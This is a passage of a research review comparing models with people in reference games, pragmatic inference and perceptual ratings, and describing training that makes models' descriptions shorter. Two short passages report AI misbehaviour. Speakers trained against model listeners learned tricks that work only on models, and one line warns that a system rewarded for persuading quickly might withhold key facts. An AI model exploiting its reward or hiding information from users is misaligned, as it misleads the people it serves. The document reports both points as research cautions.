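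The researchers made 60 sets of four-object pictures and paired them with instructions such as "In the image, point to the big hammer". They tested two models from 2023, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. For LLaVA, the surprisal of "hammer" was 2.8 bits lower when the picture showed a big hammer and a small one than when it showed four different objects, which makes the word about seven times as probable. For InstructBLIP, the difference was 3.3 bits.

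This resembles human anticipation, but a model might simply expect a sentence to name whatever appears most often in the picture, and the picture with two hammers has more hammers in it. To test this, McGee and colleagues removed the word "big". "Point to the hammer" is a poor instruction when there are two hammers, so a listener who expects clear instructions should find it more surprising there. Its surprisal was instead lower for both models, by 2.5 bits for LLaVA and 3.8 for InstructBLIP.

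The two results for LLaVA allow a rough estimate of each influence. With "big", the number of hammers and the maxim of quantity both favor the picture with two hammers, and their combined effect is 2.77 bits. Without "big", they favor different pictures, and the net effect is 2.50 bits. If the two influences add and keep the same size in both cases, the number of hammers contributes about 2.6 bits and the maxim a little over 0.1.

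Other tests gave better evidence that the models had picked up something about how people refer to things. In one, the picture showed a big hammer, a small hammer and two identical big corks, so there were as many hammers as corks. "The big hammer" was less surprising than "the big cork", which fits both corks, by 2.2 bits for LLaVA and 2.8 for InstructBLIP. In another, the researchers measured the surprisal of the size word itself. "Big" was 0.6 bits less surprising for LLaVA, and 0.3 for InstructBLIP, when the picture contained two hammers of different sizes. The number of big and small objects can't explain this, since every picture had two of each. The effect is small, as 0.6 bits makes a word only about one and a half times as probable.

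McGee and colleagues also had models describe an object for a listener, keeping the prompt the same and changing only the scene. GPT-4o mentioned size 64% of the time when the scene included another object of the same kind in a different size, and 26% of the time when it didn't. It mentioned color about half the time in both cases, so it wasn't just saying more about everything in the harder scenes. Its wording therefore depended partly on what the listener needed, although it often left out size when mentioning it would have helped. LLaVA barely changed its descriptions, and InstructBLIP never mentioned size.

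*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) produces something closer to a record of where a model looks. It uses the 18 pictures from a well-known 1999 experiment by Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide. In one of them, a boy sits with a cake and several toys. People who hear "The boy will eat" look at the cake before anyone mentions it. After "The boy will move", they look at the things he could move.

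For four versions of CLIP, the researchers calculated how much each region of the picture contributed to its match with the words so far. The one suitable object stood out from the others much more after a verb such as "eat" than after a verb such as "move". The difference was 0.27, on a scale where the contributions of the whole picture add up to 1, and it shrank to 0.03 once the sentence named the object. People show the same pattern, and the models showed it without any training on eye movements. However, the researchers chose the best of several ways to process the scores, and they left out a fifth version of CLIP whose maps of these contributions made no sense.

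### Judgments of color, sound and texture

Two people who see a color differently will have trouble with "the blue one" however well they reason about each other, so it matters whether models judge how things look and sound as people do. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate how similar two things were from written descriptions alone, such as the frequencies of two tones or the standard codes for two colors, and correlated the ratings with people's.

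The best model's correlation with human ratings was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for color, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre (the quality that makes a flute sound different from a violin). As with the tangrams, disagreement among people limited how well a model could score on consonants, where the ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at only 0.63. The models also reproduced the tendency of Western listeners to hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than two notes slightly closer together.

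Unlike the two older models, GPT-4 was trained on images, but better training on text is a likelier cause of its improvement. Training on images should have helped most with color, yet GPT-4 beat the older models' average by 0.15 on color and by 0.16 on both pitch and taste, where pictures are no help. When GPT-4 was shown the actual colors, it reached a correlation of 0.77, slightly below the 0.79 it reached from color names and the 0.84 from color codes.

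Other work does report a benefit from images. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words and found that models resembled people less on features tied to the senses and movement than on others. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was closer to people than GPT-3.5 on visual features. Training on images may not explain that improvement, though, because the two models differ in other ways, and Marjieh and colleagues' results for pitch and taste support this caution.

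Human judgments of real photographs are a harder test, because no code specifies the answer. Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4 and three versions of Claude 3 rate 360 pictures of rocks on ten scales from 1 to 9, using nearly the same instructions that 20 people had received. GPT-4o was the best or joint best model on every scale. The table shows five of the scales. The first column gives the average correlation between one person's ratings and the mean of the other 19, the second the correlation between the means of two groups of ten people, and the third GPT-4o's correlation with the mean of all 20.

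| Scale | One person and the rest | Two groups of ten | GPT-4o and everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark to light | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Fine to coarse grain | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Shell-like fractures | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Smooth to rough | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Disorganized to organized | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's ratings were closer to the group's opinion than a typical person's were on the first three scales, but they never agreed with people's ratings as well as one group of ten people agreed with another. This is partly because averaging ten people's ratings cancels out their individual quirks. Correlation also ignores any constant difference, so a rater who called every rock two points rougher than everyone else did would still correlate perfectly with them.

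People and AI systems differ more visibly when they describe whole scenes. In *Humans vs. AI*, Stadhard, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) had people and 15 multimodal systems describe 40 pictures for 15 different purposes. People's descriptions averaged 14 words and the systems' averaged 28. People also used more varied words, measured both by the share of their words that were distinct and by how unpredictable the words were. Short texts nearly always score well on the first measure because words have less chance to recur. The second usually favors longer texts, so people's higher score on it is stronger evidence that their wording was more varied.

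The researchers then turned each description into a vector and measured how far the systems' vectors were from people's. Distances were smallest for general knowledge about the scene (0.22), nearly as small for the feelings it evoked (0.23), and largest for what someone could do there (0.29). Stadhard and colleagues suggest that people find the possible actions in a scene so obvious that they write little about them, which leaves models less to learn from. Their conference abstract does not name the systems. It also does not report the distance between different people's descriptions, so it is unclear how large 0.29 is.

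### Problems with the human baseline

All of these comparisons depend on knowing how people perform, and the human scores are often less reliable than the models' scores. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a review of human baselines that found small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and scores without estimates of uncertainty. Tests of reference can have similar faults. For example, Dong and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both gave models more help than they gave people.

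One dispute shows how much such choices can change a conclusion. In 2024, Dentella and colleagues reported that people understood short written statements better than language models did, and that people answered about 90% of the questions correctly. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, gave the same text-only items to 120 new people. In one item, Mary has kissed Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether, "in this context", Mary was kissed. The official answer is no.

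Half of the participants saw the statement and the question on one page, and 85% of their answers were correct. The other half answered after the statement had disappeared, and 73% of their answers were correct. GPT-4 and Falcon-180B scored higher than the second group but not the first. The reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 scored higher than both groups.

Rakshit and colleagues argue that the second group is the better comparison because people in conversation can't replay what they heard. But a model can consult the whole text while it answers, and only the first group could do the same. GPT-4 still did worse than that group, so the claim in the paper's title is firmly established only for the reasoning models.

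Even the 85% was lower than the original 90%. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to two very easy attention-check questions, which Dentella and colleagues had counted in their score. These made up 5% of the trials, so if everyone got them right, the score on the remaining items would have been (90 − 5) / 95, or 89.5%. The easy questions therefore explain only half a point of the gap. The rest must come from different participants or some other difference in procedure.

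Rakshit and colleagues excluded 27 people from a later survey for failing such questions, and Jones, Bergen and Trott discarded responses faster than 300 milliseconds as guesses and slower than 3 seconds as lapses of attention. These exclusions are sensible in a study of comprehension, but they mean that the baseline describes people who are paying attention. A user who glances at a chatbot's description while cooking may do worse.

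Some of the answers marked wrong in the puzzle study were ordinary pragmatic inferences. About 40% of the items used verbs such as "kiss", "hug" and "greet", which describe actions that people usually return. Participants made more errors on these items because they inferred, for example, that someone had kissed Mary back. The weakest models, Bard and Gemini, had trouble with the same items. Scoring by strict logic counts this inference as an error for both people and models.

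The answer format can make a model's language ability look worse than it is. Llama-2-70B did worse than people when asked to reply yes or no. But when Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers, the official answer was more probable for every item. Dentella and colleagues had also scored 840 longer free answers from models, and Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to judge them again. For 245 of these answers, at least 80% of the people who judged the answer disagreed with the original score, and in 191 of those cases they favored the model. For more than a third of the answers, fewer than 80% of the judges agreed either way.

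Reporting only an average or the majority answer hides disagreement like this, which was also common among the annotators of *CEI*. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) notes that people also vary in how sure they are of their answers, and a single correct label doesn't record this.

### What a matching pattern can show

The octave result is the clearest example of why similar responses don't establish a similar process. People hear two notes an octave apart as alike. GPT-3 has never received a sound, yet its ratings also rose at the octave, and when the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mostly mentioned octaves for such pairs. A text model can learn from people's writing what they would say about notes without doing anything like hearing.

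When a model matches people's behavior, it shows that the model's mechanism is enough to produce the pattern, which may remove the need for a more elaborate explanation of how people do it. CLIP was trained only to pair finished captions with still pictures, not to predict the next word, but it still favored the cake at the word "eat". Shankar and colleagues think that people's early looks might come from similar links between words and things, without a special mechanism for prediction. The same doubt applies to embodied simulation. Jones, Bergen and Trott point out that their shape effect could mean that simulation isn't needed, or could be a working model of how simulation happens. Even in people, the mental picture of a nail might be a by-product of having already understood the word "horizontal".

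A mismatch between models and people can rule out an explanation more firmly than a match can support one. ImageBind's scores left most of the 47-millisecond delay unexplained, so learning to pair captions with pictures, at least as ImageBind did it, doesn't fully account for what readers do. The models probably also differ from people in preferring whatever appears most often in a picture, though McGee and colleagues didn't test people on their pictures.

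Researchers can learn more by building cases where two explanations predict different answers, such as the test that removed the word "big". In the cake experiment, only the verb changed, so either a prediction based on the whole sentence or a simple link between "eat" and cake could explain both the human results and the model's. Shankar and colleagues propose keeping the verb and changing who acts. If a picture showed a tricycle and a motorcycle, people should look at the tricycle when they hear "The toddler will ride" and at the motorcycle when they hear "The policeman will ride". A model that only linked "ride" to things with wheels would treat the two sentences alike.

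## Experiments in training models to communicate more like people

Researchers can also train models further to investigate why the models differ from people. If a little extra training closes a gap, the gap probably came from how developers originally trained the model, not from a limit on what such networks can learn. A failed attempt is weaker evidence of such a limit, because another method or a larger model might have succeeded.

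Most of the experiments try to teach models to shorten their descriptions, as people do when they keep talking about the same things. The trained models are small, with at most about 20 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published similar training experiments on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Understanding short messages without writing them

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five models from 2023 and 2024 in a game with four similar photographs, each of which was the target six times. When the model's role was to pick the target, it read messages from 54 recorded games between people. The people describing the photographs had used fewer words as those games went on.

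GPT-4 could follow these shorter messages if it had the history of the game. With the photographs in a new order each time, it was right 89% of the time in the first round and 91% in the sixth. Without the history, its accuracy fell from 88% to 84%. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reached 100% when the photographs kept the same labels throughout, but they could have done this by matching words to labels, as the models in Tan and colleagues' tangram test probably did.

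When the models were directors, they didn't shorten their own messages unless told to. Hua and Artzi tried four increasingly specific instructions.

| Instruction to the director | What GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did |
|---|---|
| Describe the target | Messages grew longer |
| Also give only as much information as the matcher needs, which may change during the game | GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages but kept introducing new words |
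| Make messages shorter and shorter | All three shortened their messages but kept introducing new words |
| Also reuse words from earlier messages, and stop changing a message that can't get any shorter | All three shortened their messages and settled on stable wording |

The other two models, IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5, mostly repeated their first message for each photograph. Hua and Artzi compared the probabilities these two models assigned to the real transcripts and to altered ones in which the director never changed a description. Both models assigned a higher probability to the altered version in all 54 games.

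The result surprised Hua and Artzi, because the models had learned from huge amounts of human text, where people often shorten their references. The last instruction produced the right behavior but applied only to this kind of game.

### Learning from television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, tried to teach models directly to shorten repeated references. They used a program to find phrases that refer to the same thing in 2,000 television scripts. For example, a character might mention "the man who fixed our boiler" and later say "the boiler man". At the later mention, the training made the short phrase more probable and the long one less probable. At the first mention it did the opposite, so that the model wouldn't learn to use names nobody could understand yet. The models also learned to write a special marker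 before referring to something again.

Hua and colleagues trained two open-weight language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them in a game without pictures. Each model had to describe one of four everyday items, such as a dustpan, without using its name, and GPT-4o-mini was the listener. Each item came up six times. Over the game, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%, from 48 to 42, while the listener became more accurate. Without training, models often wrote longer messages as the game went on.

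By the end, people's messages were 17 characters long. This figure excludes the 35.5% of the 200 participants who kept rewording their descriptions. Hua and colleagues think these participants misread the instructions, but excluding them makes the human baseline more consistent than the full group was.

The training also helped in a task closer to ordinary use, completing a reply to someone asking about a subject such as social security. GPT-4o judged whether the model referred to something already mentioned as briefly as a human agent had. After training, Gemma did so in 79% of the cases GPT-4o could decide, up from 72%, and Llama did so in 75%, up from 66%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the training, did so in 64%. GPT-4o judged only brevity, so these figures don't measure whether readers would have understood the shorter phrases.

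The training barely affected the models' general abilities. Gemma's score on a broad test rose by 0.2 points and Llama's fell by 0.8. But the models learned a pattern from scripts, with no listener who might misunderstand them. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that people shorten their messages to save effort while still being understood, whereas the models have no such reason to.

### Rewarding success and brevity

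The training in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* builds in a reason of this kind. It uses games between two models, a speaker and a listener, both based on Gemma 3 12B:

1. The models see four similar photographs and play 20 rounds, in which each photograph is the target five times.
2. In each round, the speaker writes four descriptions of the target, and the listener makes a guess from each.
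3. A program finds the shortest description that led to a correct guess. It pairs this winner with every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
4. The program picks one of the four descriptions at random and adds it, with the listener's guess, to the history that both models see in the next round.
5. After 500 games, the researchers adjust the speaker's parameters to make the winner in each pair more probable.

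For example, suppose the speaker writes "kite", "red kite", "red kite flying over a beach" and "a colorful object in the sky", and the listener guesses right only from the second and third. The speaker then learns to prefer "red kite", the shorter of those two, to each of the other descriptions.

In the rational speech act model's speaker formula, success corresponds to log Lit(w | u), which measures how well the words lead a listener to the target, and length corresponds to C(u), the cost of the words. Subtracting length from success would have required the researchers to decide how much success a word is worth, so they put success first and used length only to choose among descriptions that succeeded.

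This makes a difference when a short description is risky. Suppose "red kite" gives the right photograph a probability of 0.6 and "red kite with a long tail" gives it 0.95. In the formula, the longer description gains log(0.95 / 0.6), or 0.46, from the higher probability. If the formula subtracts 0.1 for each word, the four extra words lower the score by 0.4, so the longer description still scores higher. If it subtracts 0.15, they lower the score by 0.6, and "red kite" scores higher. The training favors "red kite" in both cases, because the simulated listener always picks the most probable photograph, so a probability of 0.6 counts as a complete success. A speaker trained this way could therefore learn to use risky short descriptions where the formula favors longer ones.

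The researchers never told the speaker to use fewer words as a game went on, and they compared descriptions only within the same round. The descriptions presumably got shorter because the listener had access to the history, and a few words can be enough after a longer description.

The trained speakers then played with people, using pictures not used in training. With photographs, messages became 41% shorter over the game while listeners' success rose by about 16%. Another speaker, trained on tangrams, shortened its messages by 29% while success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to these speakers than to the comparison models, which did not become more concise. However, people who played the photograph games had no clear preference between the speakers.

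The rule worked only with both parts. Without a preference for short messages, speakers' messages grew 7% longer over the game, because the rule no longer favored dropping unneeded words. Without the requirement to succeed, messages became short, but the listener's accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance. The researchers tested this last version only with model listeners.

This supports Jones and colleagues' suggestion that models are wordy because producing words takes them no effort. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory of reference, training of this kind could also give a model something like a stake in being understood.

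The method worked less well for a speaker based on another model, Pixtral 12B, which shortened its messages by only 13% when GPT-5-mini was the listener. For tangrams, the researchers first had to train Gemma's image encoder on descriptions written by people, because the original model couldn't describe different figures distinctly. Even after training, the tangram speaker repeated itself when it always chose the most probable next word, so the researchers had it choose words with some randomness. The repetition suggests that the tangram speaker had learned the habit less firmly than the photograph speaker.

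### Learning from where a listener looks

A correct guess shows that a description worked but not which words helped. Wright and Suhr got more detailed feedback from a model that predicts where a listener looks after each word. They trained it on about 17,000 recordings of the eye movements of people listening to descriptions of objects in photographs. In a test on new photographs, the last look it predicted was at the right object 84% of the time.

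Molmo 7B, the speaker, then described objects to this simulated listener. In one version of the training, each word's reward was how much closer it brought the predicted gaze to the target, divided by the starting distance. If the gaze started 400 pixels from the target and moved to 200 pixels away after "bottom" and to the target after "left", each word earned 0.5. The rewards for a whole description could not add up to more than 1, so words after the gaze had reached the target earned nothing.

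Another version rewarded every word equally if the gaze reached the object at any point. For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained speakers with an ordinary model listener that pointed to an object only at the end. The table shows how well people did with the resulting descriptions.

| Speaker | Objects found | Words | Seconds to find the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
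| Rewarded for each step of the gaze toward the object | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Rewarded if the gaze ever reached the object | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Rewarded for the listener's final choice | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Wright and Suhr's summary mentions the fall from 15.4 to 4.0 words and the rise from 75.2% to 80.0% in the same sentence, but no single model achieved both. The model that reached 80.0% used more than twice as many words as the model with the shortest descriptions.

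Training could also shorten descriptions without the gaze signal. When Wright and Suhr rewarded the final choice but subtracted a small penalty for each word, the average length fell from 20 words to 9.5, while the success rate with a model listener fell only from 62% to 61%. Training on human descriptions was even more effective. After training on about 88 of them, 1% of a set of 8,800, Molmo used 3.3 words on average, and the same model listener found 60% of the objects, compared with 51% for the speaker rewarded for each step of the gaze. Half of the test pictures came from the same collection as the training examples, which probably helped.

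If 88 examples can remove most of the surplus words, the wordiness is very unlikely to be a limit of the network. Ambiguity was harder to remove. Training on all 8,800 examples raised success with the model listener only to 64%, compared with 89% for descriptions by people. In photographs with several objects of the same kind, human listeners found 63% of the objects from the original Molmo's descriptions and 64% from those of the speaker rewarded for each step of the gaze. The speaker rewarded for the final choice reached 75%, still 10 points below people, but its descriptions were longer. These results fit the earlier evidence that excess length is mostly a habit, while ambiguity partly reflects a lack of ability.

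Training with a model listener can also teach a speaker tricks that only work on models. One of Wright and Suhr's speakers learned to insert extra spaces, sometimes in the middle of words, which made the synthetic voice harder to understand. Another occasionally gave coordinates instead of a description. The gaze-based rewards didn't work reliably with two other models, LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma, though Wright and Suhr had not adjusted the training settings for them.

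### Reasoning about what else the speaker could have said

Other researchers have tried to make models better at interpreting implied meaning by having them consider alternatives, as the listener does in the rational speech act model. Their experiments used only text.

In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) wrote programs that divide a task into steps and have a language model carry out some of them, without changing the model's parameters. One program describes a target among similar scenes, much as Dale and Reiter's algorithm does. The language model proposes descriptions and judges which scenes each one fits. If every description fits more than one scene, the program asks for more detail and repeats the process. With GPT-3.5, the program produced more distinctive descriptions than a single prompt when there were four or eight other scenes,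 but not when there was only one.

A second program interpreted unusual wording. "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something less direct than "Black Bart killed the sheriff", because a speaker who meant an ordinary killing would have used the simpler verb. The program had GPT-3.5 suggest how a speaker would normally describe each possible event, then ruled out any event that a simpler sentence would have described. It chose the intended reading about 80% of the time for both ordinary and unusual sentences. A single prompt did better on the ordinary sentences, getting nearly all of them right, but got nearly all of the unusual ones wrong.

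A third program handled implicatures more generally, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. It had the model check which of Grice's maxims a remark seemed to break, suggest several interpretations, and match them with the answer options. Across the three models, the odds of a right answer were about 2.1 times as high as with a single prompt. Almost all of the gain came from the two weaker models.

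Most of the improvement didn't depend on Grice's maxims and apparently came from having the model suggest several interpretations before choosing one. Without any maxims, the odds were still about 1.75 times those of the single prompt. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced the maxims with irrelevant statements, such as that the answer was "relevant to building a house", the figure was about 1.7.

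In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models, without a special program, to compare what a speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else. The model wrote short scenarios and questions, discarded the weaker ones, and answered the rest under an instruction to make this comparison. Park and colleagues then trained it on these answers without the instruction, and afterward rewarded it for answers that the model itself judged correct.

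Accuracy on three tests of implied meaning rose by an average of 5.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.5 for Qwen3-14B, which brought the larger model within a point of the available human scores. To isolate the effect of comparing alternatives, Park and colleagues repeated the training with a general instruction to reason about context. On questions about whether an indirect reply means yes or no, Qwen3-14B was right 82.7% of the time before training, 84.3% after the general training and 86.5% after training with alternatives. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the added benefit of comparing alternatives is less certain than the overall improvement.

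This training used no human labels or stronger model, so the models must already have had much of the ability they showed afterward. Kou and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning can push a model toward the literal meaning of "some", so what a model has learned to reason about matters as well as how long it reasons.

### New objects, partners and tasks

There is fairly good evidence that what the models learned carries over to new objects and listeners. The speakers trained for success and brevity worked with unfamiliar pictures, and their games with simulated listeners prepared them for people. But the researchers trained separate speakers for photographs and tangrams, so it isn't clear whether a speaker trained on one would shorten its descriptions of the other. The clearest example of transfer to a new task comes from training on television scripts, although the models improved less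 than people do.

People can also extend an agreement about names to things they have not talked about. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), 151 pairs played with tangrams, and the names they agreed on influenced how they communicated about figures they had not discussed. None of the training studies tested whether models can do this.

It is also unclear whether the trained models were adapting to a particular partner. Hua and colleagues' models could have learned simply to shorten anything already mentioned. Their training examples didn't show whether the listener had understood, and the researchers did not try to teach models to return to longer descriptions when a listener is confused, leaving that to later work. The speakers trained for success and brevity see the listener's guesses and could learn to respond to them, but each speaker kept the same listener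 throughout the published games.

People keep track of different partners separately. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people heard one speaker who favored "some" and another who favored "many", and came to expect different usage from each. The equivalent test for a model trained as a speaker would replace the listener halfway through a game. A model that was adapting to its partner should go back to fuller descriptions for the new listener, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's directors did with people who had not taken part in the earlier conversation. A model that had learned only to shorten repeated references would keep using the short names.

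People may also interpret a short message differently when it comes from a machine rather than a person. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that researchers had tested speaker models that plan around a listener's changing knowledge only with simulated listeners, which never wonder whether the speaker has overlooked something. The photograph and tangram games involved people, but the target was always one of four visible pictures. Outside a game, a short message may leave out something the listener needs to know. The researchers who ran those games warn that a system rewarded for persuading someone quickly might withhold important facts about a product.

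However, people also sometimes use the same short name with everyone. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) cites evidence that when adapting to a particular partner brings no benefit, people settle on wording that suits their partners in general. It also warns that a speaker trained with only one listener can develop names that suit that listener alone, and trains its own speaker with several. For a chatbot that talks to millions of strangers, a short name that nearly everyone understands may be more useful than one specific to a single user, as long as the chatbot notices when someone doesn't understand it.
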